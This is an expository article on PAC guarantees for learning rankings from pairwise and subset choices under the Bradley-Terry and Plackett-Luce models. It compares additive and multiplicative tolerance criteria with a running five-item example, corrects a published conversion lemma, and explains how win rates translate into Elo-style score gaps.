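# PAC guarantees for learning rankings from pairwise and subset choices under the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models

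## Preference data, scores and the meaning of a PAC guarantee

Ranking from choices is the task of recovering an order over n items from many noisy judgements about which item people prefer. The items may be chess players, wines, search results or answers written by an AI system. A person sees two of them, or a handful, and picks a favourite; an algorithm uses the picks to return a best item or an order of all the items. People disagree, and the same person may answer differently on another day, so no finite number of picks makes the result certain. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee is a theorem about how many picks suffice for the result to lie within a chosen tolerance of the truth, with a chosen probability. Such a theorem needs an assumption about how people choose, usually the Bradley-Terry model for pairs or its extension to larger sets, the Plackett-Luce model.

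### From two answers to several

On LMArena, a public website now called Arena, two anonymous language models answer a visitor's question side by side and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn these votes into a leaderboard. Developers collect similar votes for training. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how they fit a reward function, which gives each answer a number, so that the difference between two numbers predicts which answer people will prefer. The items being compared are language models for the leaderboard but individual answers in training.

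The Bradley-Terry model gives every item i a positive number θ_i, its score. When a person sees only i and j, the chance that the person chooses i is the win probability

p_ij = θ_i / (θ_i + θ_j).

The odds of i over j are therefore θ_i/θ_j, and an item with twice the score of its rival wins twice as often as it loses. The win rate, the fraction of votes that i actually received against j, is only an estimate of p_ij. Many authors work with the log-score, the natural logarithm of θ_i, because the formula then depends on a plain difference:

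p_ij = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ln θ_i − ln θ_j))).

Now let the person see a subset S of k answers and name the favourite. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, a paper on gathering human feedback for language models, adopts Bradley-Terry for two answers and Plackett-Luce for more. Under Plackett-Luce, the chance that i wins is its share of the total score on show:

Pr(i | S) = θ_i / (sum of θ_j over all j in S).

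If S contains only i and j, the sum is θ_i + θ_j and the winner formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. The winner formula is also called multinomial logit.

The same scores also determine the probability of every ranking of S. The model draws a winner from S and ranks it first, then draws a winner from the remaining items and ranks it second, and so on until every item is ranked. The probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of the draws.

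The running example is five answers to one question, with scores A = 1.00, B = 0.90, C = 0.50, D = 0.02 and E = 0.01. The table gives the probability that a person chooses the row answer over the column answer.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** (1.00) | – | 0.526 | 0.667 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| **B** (0.90) | 0.474 | – | 0.643 | 0.978 | 0.989 |
| **C** (0.50) | 0.333 | 0.357 | – | 0.962 | 0.980 |
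| **D** (0.02) | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.038 | – | 0.667 |
| **E** (0.01) | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.333 | – |

A and B are nearly evenly matched, although their scores differ by 0.10. D beats E two times in three, as often as A beats C, with a score difference of only 0.01.

If a person chooses among A, B and C, the scores add up to 2.40, so A wins with probability 1.00/2.40 = 0.417, B with 0.375 and C with 0.208. If the person ranks all three, the order A, B, C has probability 0.417 × 0.90/1.40 = 0.268, the highest of the six possible orders. Three of the six orders put A above B, and their probabilities add up to 0.526, the figure in the table for a direct contest. In general, i stands above j in a Plackett-Luce ranking with probability θ_i/(θ_i + θ_j), whatever else the ranking contains. Szörényi, Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2015) build on this property in *Online Rank Elicitation for Plackett-Luce*.

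Multiplying all five scores by ten would not change the table, because the factor cancels in every fraction. Choices can therefore determine the scores only up to a common factor. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, also show the converse, that any two lists of scores with the same choice probabilities differ only by such a factor. A statement like "the scores differ by less than 0.05" has no meaning until the scale is fixed, so authors fix it by convention. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2018), in *PAC Ranking from Pairwise and Listwise Queries*, set the largest score to 1, as in the example.

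The model is a strong assumption. Five items form ten pairs, whose win probabilities could in principle all vary freely, but under the model four free numbers fix all ten. For n items, Fang and colleagues count n − 1 free parameters in place of n(n − 1)/2 probabilities. The probabilities are linked because odds multiply along a chain. The odds of A over B are 1.11 and those of B over C are 1.80, so the odds of A over C are their product, 2.00. An algorithm can therefore learn something about A and C without ever showing them together, which accounts for most of the saving in queries.

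### Fixed value plus random noise

The same formulas can also be derived from a model of how a person might choose. Each item has a fixed value, the same for everyone. Each time a person chooses, independent random noise is added to each item's value, and the person takes the item with the highest total. Economists call this a random-utility model. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed it for pairs in 1927 with normally distributed noise. Plackett-Luce results if the noise instead follows the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability that the noise is at most x is exp(−exp(−x)).

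The calculation is short. Let the fixed value of item i be its log-score, ln θ_i. Its disturbed value then stays below x with probability exp(−θ_i exp(−x)), and its density at x is θ_i exp(−x) exp(−θ_i exp(−x)). Write Θ for the sum of the scores in S. The other items all stay below x with probability exp(−(Θ − θ_i) exp(−x)), because independent probabilities multiply and the exponents add. Item i wins if it lands at some x while the rest stay below, so its chance of winning is the integral over all x of

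θ_i exp(−x) exp(−Θ exp(−x)),

which equals θ_i/Θ, the Plackett-Luce formula. Sorting the disturbed values from high to low gives a Plackett-Luce ranking in the same way. The scale question also looks natural from here: adding a constant to everyone's value changes no choice, and it multiplies every score by the same factor.

Hamilton and colleagues recount a 1967 argument for Gumbel noise by Thompson and Singh, in which a sensation arises from many small stimuli. If the sensation is the average of the stimuli, the noise is approximately normal, which gives Thurstone's model. If it is their maximum, the noise is approximately Gumbel for many common kinds of stimulus, which gives the Bradley-Terry model. The argument is hard to test on pairwise data because, as Hamilton and colleagues note, the two fitted models are usually very similar. Gumbel noise is also more practical for subsets, since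 the winning probabilities have no closed formula under normal noise.

### What people report, and who picks the question

A query shows a pair or subset to a person once and collects one response. With winner feedback, the person names only the favourite. With top-m feedback, the person lists the m favourites in order, which under the model are the first m draws of a ranking. Winner feedback is the case m = 1. If someone sees all five answers in the example and reports "B, then A", the response is top-2 feedback and has probability 0.90/2.43 × 1.00/1.53 = 0.242.

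The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) sets out two further conditions that the theory usually imposes. A pair has the same win probability every time it is shown, and the response to one query does not depend on earlier responses. These conditions fail when a judge tires or fashions shift over a month, even if the formula fits on any given day. Where judges may declare a tie, some authors give each item half a point, which on average is the same as tossing a coin for the winner.

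An adaptive algorithm chooses each query based on earlier responses. After a few dozen votes, it can stop comparing A with E and use the remaining queries to compare A with B. Ren and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which adaptive querying came close to the accuracy of non-adaptive querying with about 3% of the samples. With logged data, someone else, or chance, has already decided which items were compared, and sometimes those comparisons are not enough to rank every item. If the log compares A, B and C with one another, and D with E, but contains no vote between the two groups, then each group's scores have their own unknown scale, and more votes within the groups cannot place D relative to C. Fang and colleagues therefore list a connected network of comparisons as a necessary condition for ranking all the items.

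### Tolerance, error probability and sample complexity

If two items have equal scores, each beats the other with probability exactly 1/2, and no finite number of votes can establish whether that probability is above or below 1/2. If the scores are close but unequal, a finite number of votes is enough, but that number may be very large. PAC guarantees therefore include a tolerance ε, which allows mistakes between items that are nearly tied. The tolerance applies either to scores or to win probabilities, depending on the paper.

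The second parameter, δ, bounds the chance of failure. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC if it stops and, with probability at least 1 − δ, returns an output that is correct up to the tolerance ε. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) applies this requirement to a single near-best item, and *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) applies it to an order of all n items. The probability is over the randomness in people's responses and in the algorithm's own choices. The scores are fixed and unknown, and the guarantee must hold for every list of scores that the assumptions allow. With δ = 0.05, if the whole procedure were repeated from scratch many times, at most about one run in twenty would give an unacceptable output. A successful ranking run orders every pair correctly, except those excused by the tolerance, so δ = 0.05 does not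 mean that 5% of the pairs may be wrong.

Sample complexity is the number of queries an algorithm needs to meet its guarantee, but definitions differ slightly. Saha and Gopalan count the expected number of queries before the algorithm stops. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) instead uses the smallest number Q such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm stops within Q queries and is right. This second kind of bound does not limit the number of queries in the remaining runs, as Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out, so it does not by itself bound the average. Both definitions count every query as one, whatever its size. Reading ten long answers before naming a favourite therefore counts the same as reading two, which matters when a result compares large subsets with pairs.

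### Telling a biased coin from a fair one

Nearly every bound in this subject contains the factor 1/ε², which a coin-tossing example can explain. Suppose a coin comes up heads with probability either 1/2 or 1/2 + ε, and we toss it T times to find out which. The observed fraction of heads has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√T). We can tell the two cases apart only once this standard deviation is down to roughly ε, so T must grow like 1/ε².

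To see that this many tosses suffice, call the coin biased if the fraction of heads exceeds 1/2 + ε/2. The verdict is wrong only if the fraction strays from the truth by at least ε/2 in one particular direction. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent trials, limits the chance of that to exp(−2T(ε/2)²) = exp(−Tε²/2). Setting this equal to δ gives

T = (2/ε²) ln(1/δ).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1 that is about 1,840 tosses.

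The lecture notes *Information and Coding Theory* (Tulsiani, 2025) prove that no rule can manage with far fewer tosses. The proof measures the evidence in a toss by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average amount by which one toss favours the true coin over the other in log-likelihood. For ε up to 1/4, this is at most 4ε² per toss, and divergence adds up over independent tosses, so T tosses supply at most 4Tε². A rule that identifies each coin correctly nine times in ten must behave very differently under the two coins. Pinsker's inequality, which gives the minimum divergence needed for a given difference in behaviour, implies that the total must be at least 1.28. Hence T is at least 0.32/ε², or 128 tosses for ε = 0.05. This bound applies to every rule with that accuracy, because the proof assumes nothing about how the rule works.

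The gap between 128 and 1,840 is wide, and a normal approximation puts the real requirement near 660. But both bounds grow as 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples the tosses, and growth rates are what mostly matter in the theory. The upper bound is written O(1/ε²) and the lower bound Ω(1/ε²), each up to a constant factor. Higher confidence requires far fewer additional tosses, because δ enters only through a logarithm. Going from δ = 0.1 to δ = 0.001 multiplies the upper bound by three. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) refines the same argument to show that reliably finding the one biased coin among n takes on the order of n/ε² tosses.

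Querying a pair of items repeatedly is like flipping a biased coin. Deciding which of A and B is better requires distinguishing a win probability of 0.526 from one of 0.474, and the majority is right nine times in ten only after about 600 queries. A and C need only about 15 queries for the same accuracy, and a single query orders C and D correctly 96% of the time. An algorithm that must order all five items exactly will use nearly all its queries on A and B, whereas one with a tolerance wide enough to allow an error on that pair does not need those queries.

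### History

The logician Ernst Zermelo published the pairwise model in 1929, for rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom it is named, rediscovered it independently in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula for subsets from a version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom that the odds between two items do not depend on which other items are offered. Robin Plackett gave the model for whole rankings in 1975. They all wanted to describe or fit choices. The question of how many choices to collect came later, from work on multi-armed bandits, in which a learner repeatedly tries options with unknown average rewards. Even-Dar and colleagues brought PAC guarantees into that field in 2002. Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims replaced the numerical rewards with pairwise contests in 2009, under the name dueling bandits, and studied the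 PAC version in 2011. Szörényi and colleagues extended the PAC version to Plackett-Luce in 2015, still with pairwise queries. Saha and Gopalan published PAC guarantees for queries that show larger subsets in 2018, as did Ren and colleagues.

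## When a ranking counts as approximately correct

The tolerance ε can limit either the difference between scores or the distance of a win probability from 1/2, and the same ε allows different mistakes on the two scales. The criterion also depends on the algorithm's output, which may be a single good item, an unordered set of ℓ good items, or an order of all n items. Each type of output has an additive criterion, which uses scores, and a multiplicative criterion, which uses win probabilities. Both are defined by the true scores; the effect of estimation errors in the win rates is a separate question.

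### Tolerance on scores

With the largest score set to 1, let θ_[ℓ] be the ℓ-th largest score. The additive definitions are:

- An item i is ε-best if θ_i ≥ 1 − ε.
- A set of ℓ items is ε-top-ℓ if every item in it has a score of at least θ_[ℓ] − ε.
- An order of all n items is an ε-ranking if it places a worse item above a better one only where their scores differ by less than ε.

Saha and Gopalan define the ε-best item and the ε-ranking this way in *Active Ranking*. The definition of the ε-top-ℓ set comes from the 2018 paper by Ren and colleagues. They also let a misordered pair differ by exactly ε, which makes no practical difference.

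Ren and colleagues illustrate their definition with four items with scores 1.0, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.87, taking ℓ = 2 and ε = 0.02. The second-largest score is 0.90, so every item with a score of at least 0.88 qualifies, and any two of the first three items form an ε-top-2 set. The items with scores 0.90 and 0.89 form such a set even though it omits the best item, because the definition compares each chosen item only with the ℓ-th best item.

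An ε-ranking meets a stricter condition. Its first item is always ε-best, and its first ℓ items always form an ε-top-ℓ set. If an item i is in the first ℓ places but does not belong there, some item j from the true top ℓ must be below it. The ranking has misordered this pair, so θ_i > θ_j − ε. Since θ_j ≥ θ_[ℓ], it follows that θ_i > θ_[ℓ] − ε. In the four-item example, an ε-ranking could not place the best item below second, because an item with a score of 0.90 or less would then be above an item with a score of 1.0.

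The tolerance applies to each pair separately, so a chain of near-ties cannot always be ordered freely. Suppose three items have scores 1.00, 0.96 and 0.92, and ε = 0.05. A ranking may swap the first two or the last two, but it may not put the third above the first, since their scores differ by 0.08. Only three of the six orders are acceptable.

However, the criterion does not limit how many places an item may move. If a hundred items all have scores between 0.96 and 1.00, every order is a 0.05-ranking, including one with the best item in last place. Measures based on positions would count that as a very large error.

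The PAC criterion is also all-or-nothing, so a ranking fails if it misorders even one pair whose scores differ by more than ε. In their simulations, Saha and Gopalan report a softer measure based on Kendall's tau, the fraction of pairs that a ranking misorders. Their version counts only misordered pairs whose scores differ by more than ε. With 1,000 items there are 499,500 pairs, so one such mistake gives a loss of about 0.000002.

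### Tolerance on win probabilities

The multiplicative definitions replace score differences with the outcome of a direct contest:

- An item i is ε-best if it beats the best item with probability greater than 1/2 − ε.
- A set of ℓ items is ε-top-ℓ if p_ij ≥ 1/2 − ε for every item i in the set and every item j outside it.
- An order of all n items is an ε-ranking if it places a worse item above a better one only where the better item's win probability is below 1/2 + ε.

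Szörényi and colleagues introduced the item and ranking versions for the Plackett-Luce model. They targeted the most probable ranking, which under the model lists items from highest score to lowest. They accepted any ranking that differs from it only on pairs with win probabilities close to 1/2.

The name "multiplicative" comes from what the condition means for the scores. If i is the better item, a ranking may not put j above i when

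θ_i / (θ_i + θ_j) ≥ 1/2 + ε.

The chance that j wins is then at most 1/2 − ε, and since the odds of i over j are θ_i/θ_j, the condition becomes

θ_i ≥ θ_j (1/2 + ε) / (1/2 − ε).

For ε = 0.05, the factor is 0.55/0.45 ≈ 1.22. A ranking must order a pair correctly whenever one score is at least 22% larger than the other, however small both scores are. This criterion depends only on the ratio of the scores, so the largest score doesn't have to be fixed at a particular value.

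A fixed ratio of scores is a fixed difference of log-scores, so the multiplicative criterion is additive on the logarithmic scale. For ε = 0.05 the permitted difference is ln 1.22, or about 0.20, and for small ε it is close to 4ε. In *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026) call a ranking ε-accurate if it misorders two items only when their utilities, the fixed values in a random-utility model, differ by less than ε. They present the criterion as new, but they also show that for a known noise distribution it is equivalent to a tolerance on win probabilities. Under Plackett-Luce, where the utilities are the log-scores, it is the multiplicative criterion with ε measured as a difference of log-scores.

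Win probabilities also exist in models without scores. In *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017) define a near-best item and a near-correct ranking only by requiring that p_ij be at least 1/2 − ε. They assume only that the items have a true order and that the win probabilities vary along it in a regular way. The additive criterion does not apply there because there are no scores to subtract.

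For sets, the two definitions differ in more than scale. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, compare every chosen item with every omitted one. For the four scores 1.0, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.87, again with ε = 0.02, any acceptable pair must now include the best item, because an item needs a score of at least 0.923 to beat it with probability 0.48. This rules out the pair with scores 0.90 and 0.89 but allows the pair with scores 1.0 and 0.87, which the additive definition rules out. Ren, Liu and Shroff had proved a lower bound on the number of queries for their 2018 definition, and they had to prove a new one for this definition.

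### Exact recovery

Exact recovery is the case ε = 0, where the algorithm must return the true best item, top set or order with probability at least 1 − δ. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, call such an algorithm δ-correct. The answer must be unique, so they assume that the ℓ-th best item is strictly better than the next one. Ties elsewhere are allowed when the goal is only to find the top set, but recovering the whole order exactly requires all n scores to be different.

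A PAC algorithm also gives an exact answer if ε is small enough. If ε is below the difference between the ℓ-th and the next score, only the true top set satisfies the additive definition. In the running example, with scores A = 1.00, B = 0.90, C = 0.50, D = 0.02 and E = 0.01, the top three are at least 0.48 above the rest, so any additive tolerance below 0.48 is enough to find them exactly. Finding the whole order exactly requires a smaller tolerance. An additive tolerance must be no larger than 0.01, the difference between D and E at the bottom of the list. A multiplicative tolerance must be no larger than 0.026, because the closest pair on that scale is A and B at the top, where A wins with probability 0.526.

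In practice, nobody knows these gaps beforehand, so nobody knows which ε is small enough. If the guarantee has the form n/ε², setting ε = 0 makes it vacuous, as *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* points out. Exact recovery needs algorithms that keep querying until the data separate the items.

### One tolerance, different answers

The table lists every output that each criterion accepts for the running example at ε = 0.05.

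| Output | Additive criterion | Multiplicative criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Best item | A | A or B |
| Top 2 | {A, B} | {A, B} |
| Top 4 | any four of the five answers | {A, B, C, D} |
| Ranking | A B C D E or A B C E D | A B C D E or B A C D E |

The additive criterion accepts any four answers as a top-4 set, even one without A, because subtracting the tolerance from the fourth-largest score, 0.02, gives a negative number, which every score exceeds.

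The scores of A and B differ by 0.10, so an additive 0.05-ranking cannot swap them, but it can swap D and E, whose scores differ by 0.01. The multiplicative criterion has the opposite effect. It lets a ranking swap A and B, because A beats B with probability 0.526, which is below 0.55, but not D and E, because D beats E with probability 0.667.

The general pattern follows from the formula for the win probability. Subtracting 1/2 from it gives

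p_ij − 1/2 = (θ_i − θ_j) / (2(θ_i + θ_j)).

The multiplicative criterion therefore requires the correct order once the score difference reaches 2ε(θ_i + θ_j), while the additive criterion requires it once the difference reaches ε. The thresholds are equal when the scores add up to 1/2. The additive criterion is stricter above that sum, and the multiplicative criterion below it. The multiplicative threshold is 0.19 for A and B and 0.003 for D and E.

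For a single near-best item, one of the two scores is always 1, so the sum is above 1/2 and the additive criterion is stricter. Saha and Gopalan use both criteria. *PAC Battling Bandits* uses the win-probability criterion, under which an acceptable item's score must be at least (1/2 − ε)/(1/2 + ε) times the best score. *Active Ranking* and *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* use the additive one. At ε = 0.05, an acceptable item needs a score of at least 0.818 in the first paper but at least 0.95 in the other two. Guaranteeing 0.95 under the win-probability criterion requires ε = 0.0128, which makes a bound proportional to 1/ε² about fifteen times larger. Two bounds of n/ε² can therefore differ by that factor for the same accuracy, even if their hidden constants are equal.

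The additive criterion also depends on which other items are in the pool. Suppose a sixth answer F, which beats A four times in five, joins the example. F now has the largest score, which is set to 1, and the other scores shrink by a factor of four, so A falls to 0.25 and B to 0.225. They now differ by only 0.025, so an additive 0.05-ranking may swap them, although people choose between A and B as before. On a leaderboard that keeps gaining much stronger models, a fixed additive tolerance permits more and more mistakes among the older ones. Under a fixed multiplicative tolerance, whether a ranking may swap two items does not depend on the other items in the pool.

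### Which mistakes matter

Often only the top of a ranking matters. Goldberger and Rudi give the examples of someone choosing one language model from the Arena leaderboard, a funding programme that supports the five best proposals, and a streaming service that displays a list of ten. In other cases, a slower and more expensive evaluation decides among the top items. In the running example, the order of D and E does not matter to someone who will use only the best answer. The additive criterion suits these uses because it tolerates mistakes between low-scoring items but is strict between high-scoring ones.

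The user may not need that strictness. People prefer B to A 47% of the time, so many users would not notice if B were chosen instead. They could accept the multiplicative criterion for the best item and skip the queries needed to separate A from B. The position of the cut matters too. If a shortlist holds four of the five answers, the true top four exclude E, but the additive criterion also accepts a shortlist with E in place of D, even though two in three people prefer D to E.

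When someone uses the whole order, for instance to predict which of any two answers people will prefer, a mistake at the bottom can be more serious than one at the top. Swapping A and B raises the share of their contests predicted wrongly from 47.4% to 52.6%, while swapping D and E raises it from 33% to 67%. Under the multiplicative criterion, the first swap is acceptable and the second is not. Learning the choice probabilities on every subset is a separate goal, because even a perfect order does not determine them.

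The additive criterion can leave much of an order undetermined. Saha and Gopalan simulate a model with twenty items whose scores are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/20. Items 11 to 20 have scores between 0.091 and 0.05, so at ε = 0.05 an additive ranking may list them in any order, even though item 11 beats item 20 in 65% of their contests. When a list has one outstanding item and many weak ones, an additive guarantee may determine only which item comes first.

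Alovisetti and colleagues object to the additive criterion on these grounds. They prove that when every query shows all the items and returns only the winner, the worst-case number of queries needed for an ε-accurate ranking grows in inverse proportion to the smallest winning probability of any item. Saha and Gopalan's additive bounds for winner feedback contain no such term. Alovisetti and colleagues attribute the difference to the criterion. Items that almost never win have scores close to zero, so an additive ranking may leave them in any order, and the bound does not include the queries needed to order them.

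In the running example, if every query shows all five answers, D or E wins only once in 81 queries on average. D has the same odds against E as A has against C, so about 15 wins by D or E are enough to order the two correctly nine times in ten, but getting those wins takes about 1,200 queries. Ordering A and B with the same accuracy takes only about 770, because A or B wins most queries.

The objection is much weaker when the algorithm may choose which items to show. It can then show D and E alone and needs only about 15 queries to compare them, against about 600 for A and B. With pairwise queries, the additive criterion at ε = 0.05 therefore requires the comparison of A and B, which takes far more queries, but not that of D and E. Alovisetti and colleagues leave the choice of subsets to future work, so their lower bound does not cover this case.

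### Converting one criterion into the other

A guarantee of one type implies a guarantee of the other type with a different tolerance. Suppose all scores lie between a and b, with a greater than zero. The sum θ_i + θ_j is then between 2a and 2b, and the formula for p_ij − 1/2 gives, for a better item i and a worse item j,

(θ_i − θ_j)/(4b) ≤ p_ij − 1/2 ≤ (θ_i − θ_j)/(4a).

If a ranking meets the additive criterion with tolerance ε, any pair it misorders has a score difference below ε. By the right-hand inequality, the better item in such a pair wins with probability below 1/2 + ε/(4a), so the ranking meets the multiplicative criterion with tolerance ε/(4a).

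If a ranking meets the multiplicative criterion with tolerance ε, then p_ij − 1/2 is below ε for every pair it misorders. By the left-hand inequality, the scores of such a pair differ by less than 4bε, so the ranking meets the additive criterion with tolerance 4bε.

Only the conversion from an additive guarantee to a multiplicative one needs a lower bound on the scores. When the largest score is 1, a multiplicative ε-ranking is always an additive 4ε-ranking, however small the other scores are. An additive 0.05-ranking can therefore be found by running a multiplicative algorithm with ε = 0.0125. If the algorithm's query count is proportional to 1/ε², this takes 16 times as many queries as running it with ε = 0.05.

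Converting an additive tolerance to a multiplicative one can loosen the guarantee far more. In the running example a is 0.01, so an additive tolerance of 0.05 becomes a multiplicative tolerance of 1.25, which guarantees nothing because a win probability cannot exceed 1/2 by more than 1/2. To obtain a multiplicative tolerance of 0.05 by this route, the additive tolerance must be 0.002, and a sample count proportional to 1/ε² would grow by a factor of 625. Authors often avoid such cases by assuming a bounded score ratio. If the largest score is 1 and no score is more than C times another, a can be set to 1/C, and an additive tolerance ε becomes a multiplicative tolerance of Cε/4.

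For a near-best item, neither conversion needs an assumption about the other scores, because the chosen item is always compared with an item of score 1 and the definition keeps its own score close to 1. An additive tolerance ε is then equivalent to a multiplicative tolerance of ε/(2(2 − ε)), or about ε/4.

### An error in a published conversion

Lemma 4 in Saha and Gopalan's *Active Ranking* gives a conversion of this kind with different constants. It states that an algorithm with an additive guarantee at tolerance ε also has a multiplicative guarantee at every tolerance up to ε/(4b), and that an algorithm with a multiplicative guarantee at ε also has an additive one at every tolerance up to 4aε(1 + ε). The words "up to" are a problem because a smaller tolerance is a stronger guarantee, so the lemma would turn an approximate ranking into one that is correct at tolerances arbitrarily close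 to zero.

Two pairs of scores show that both claims are false. Let a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, and suppose the top score in the list is 0.9.

Two further items, with scores 0.14 and 0.10, are a counterexample to the claim that starts from the additive criterion. Their scores differ by 0.04, which is less than ε = 0.05, so a ranking that meets the additive criterion may swap them. The better item wins with probability 0.14/0.24 = 0.583, which exceeds 1/2 by 0.083. This excess is larger than the lemma's multiplicative tolerance of 0.05/3.6, or about 0.014, but within the corrected tolerance of ε/(4a) = 0.125.

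The claim that starts from the multiplicative criterion fails for the top item and an item with a score of 0.8. The top item beats the other with probability 0.9/1.7 = 0.529, so a ranking that meets the multiplicative criterion may swap them. Their scores differ by 0.1, which exceeds the lemma's additive tolerance of 4 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 1.05 = 0.021. The corrected tolerance, 4bε = 0.18, again allows the swap.

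These examples refute the lemma even though they are single rankings and the lemma is about algorithms. An algorithm could estimate all the scores very accurately and then swap a pair that can be swapped under its criterion. It would still meet its own guarantee but violate the one claimed in the lemma.

The calculations in the proof are correct apart from small misprints, but they establish the converse implications. Saha and Gopalan show that if two scores differ by at least ε, the win probability exceeds 1/2 by at least ε/(4b). A ranking that misorders no pair with such a win probability therefore misorders no pair with such a score difference, so a multiplicative guarantee at ε/(4b) implies an additive guarantee at ε. They also show that a win probability of at least 1/2 + ε requires a score difference of at least 4aε(1 + ε), so an additive guarantee at 4aε(1 + ε) implies a multiplicative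 guarantee at ε. Both implications agree with the conversion derived above, and the one from additive to multiplicative is slightly sharper.

Saha and Gopalan use the lemma to conclude that their criterion is equivalent to that of Szörényi and colleagues under a mild boundedness assumption. This still holds after the correction, up to constants, as long as a and b are fixed. Converting an additive tolerance into a multiplicative one and back multiplies it by b/a, so a query count proportional to 1/ε² may grow by a factor of (b/a)². This factor does not depend on n, so growth rates in n and ε are the same under both criteria. The factor is 81 for scores between 0.1 and 0.9, and 10,000 for the five answers in the running example.

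## How win rates translate into score gaps

An algorithm observes only wins and losses, so it has to turn win rates into statements about scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model the ratio of two scores equals the odds of a win, which are the win probability divided by the probability of losing:

θ_i/θ_j = p_ij / (1 − p_ij).

Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a gap between log-scores:

ln θ_i − ln θ_j = ln(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)).

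This quantity is called the log-odds. Leaderboards usually report it in Elo points, the units of chess ratings. The conversion in *ArtifactArena* (2026), which ranks language models through games between things they have built, is typical:

rating = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × log-score.

One unit of log-score is therefore worth about 174 points, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

| Win probability | Score ratio | Log-score gap | Elo points |
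|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 0.20 | 35 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.10 | 191 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 2.20 | 382 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 | 798 |

Equal steps in win probability do not require equal steps in rating. Raising a win probability from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 35 Elo points, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 takes 416. Gaps in log-score or Elo points add up along a chain of items because the odds multiply. In the running example, with scores A = 1.00, B = 0.90, C = 0.50, D = 0.02 and E = 0.01, A leads B by 18 points and B leads C by 102, so A leads C by 120. D also leads E by 120 points, and the whole list spans 800.

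The factor of 400 is a convention. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of human votes on a French chatbot arena, points out that it affects the reporting scale but not the fitted probabilities or the order of the models. It does matter to anyone converting points back into win probabilities. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) includes a conversion table for its Arena case study that uses powers of e where the usual formula has powers of 10. In that table, a 400-point lead means a win probability of 0.73 and a 100-point lead means 0.56, compared with 0.91 and 0.64 on the usual scale.

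### How errors grow in the conversion

A win rate always contains some error, and the conversion magnifies it. The slope of ln(p/(1 − p)) is 1/p + 1/(1 − p), or 1/(p(1 − p)). If the win rate is off by a small amount η, the estimated log-score gap is therefore off by about

η / (p(1 − p)).

This is 4η for an even match, about 11η at a win probability of 0.90 and about 101η at 0.99.

The formula is accurate only when η is small compared with both p and 1 − p. Suppose A beats E in 99% of comparisons and the measured win rate could be anywhere between 0.985 and 0.995. The estimated log-score gap then lies between 4.18 and 5.29, a range of more than 190 Elo points that is not symmetric around the true value of 4.60. If A wins every comparison, as happens in more than a third of runs of 100, the estimated gap is infinite. *ArtifactArena* uses a normal prior on ratings with a mean of 1000 and a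 standard deviation of 800. The prior fixes the midpoint of the scale and keeps the rating of an unbeaten item finite.

Hoeffding's inequality shows how many comparisons a given accuracy takes. After T comparisons, the chance that the win rate misses the win probability by η or more, in either direction, is at most 2 exp(−2Tη²). Setting this equal to δ gives

T = ln(2/δ) / (2η²).

With T = 738 comparisons, the error in the win rate is at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, whatever the win probability. In an even match, this determines the log-score gap to within about 0.2, or 35 Elo points. In a lopsided match, the win rate must be much more accurate to determine the gap this closely. The next table gives the number of comparisons that determine the gap to within 0.2 with 95% confidence. One column uses Hoeffding's inequality, and the other uses a normal approximation with the actual variance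 of the win rate, p(1 − p)/T.

| Win probability | Win-rate error allowed | Comparisons (Hoeffding) | Comparisons (normal approximation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.050 | 738 | 384 |
| 0.75 | 0.038 | 1,310 | 512 |
| 0.90 | 0.018 | 5,690 | 1,070 |
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 470,000 | 9,700 |

Most of the growth in the Hoeffding column occurs because Hoeffding's inequality does not account for the fact that a win rate near 0 or 1 fluctuates less than one near 1/2. A win rate of 0.99 actually requires about 25 times as many comparisons as an even match, while Hoeffding's inequality gives a factor of more than 600. The remaining 25-fold increase arises because nearly all the information about the gap in a lopsided match comes from upsets, and 9,700 comparisons contain only about 97 of them.

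Saha and Gaillard (2024), in *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Don't Repeat the Moves*, replace Hoeffding's inequality with a Bernstein bound, which includes the variance. Their margin of error for a win rate p̂ after T comparisons is

√(2p̂(1 − p̂)x/T) + 3x/T,

where a larger x gives more confidence. For a win rate of 0.99 after 10,000 comparisons, the margin at 95% confidence is about 0.004, compared with 0.014 from Hoeffding's inequality. For an even match the Bernstein margin is slightly the wider of the two.

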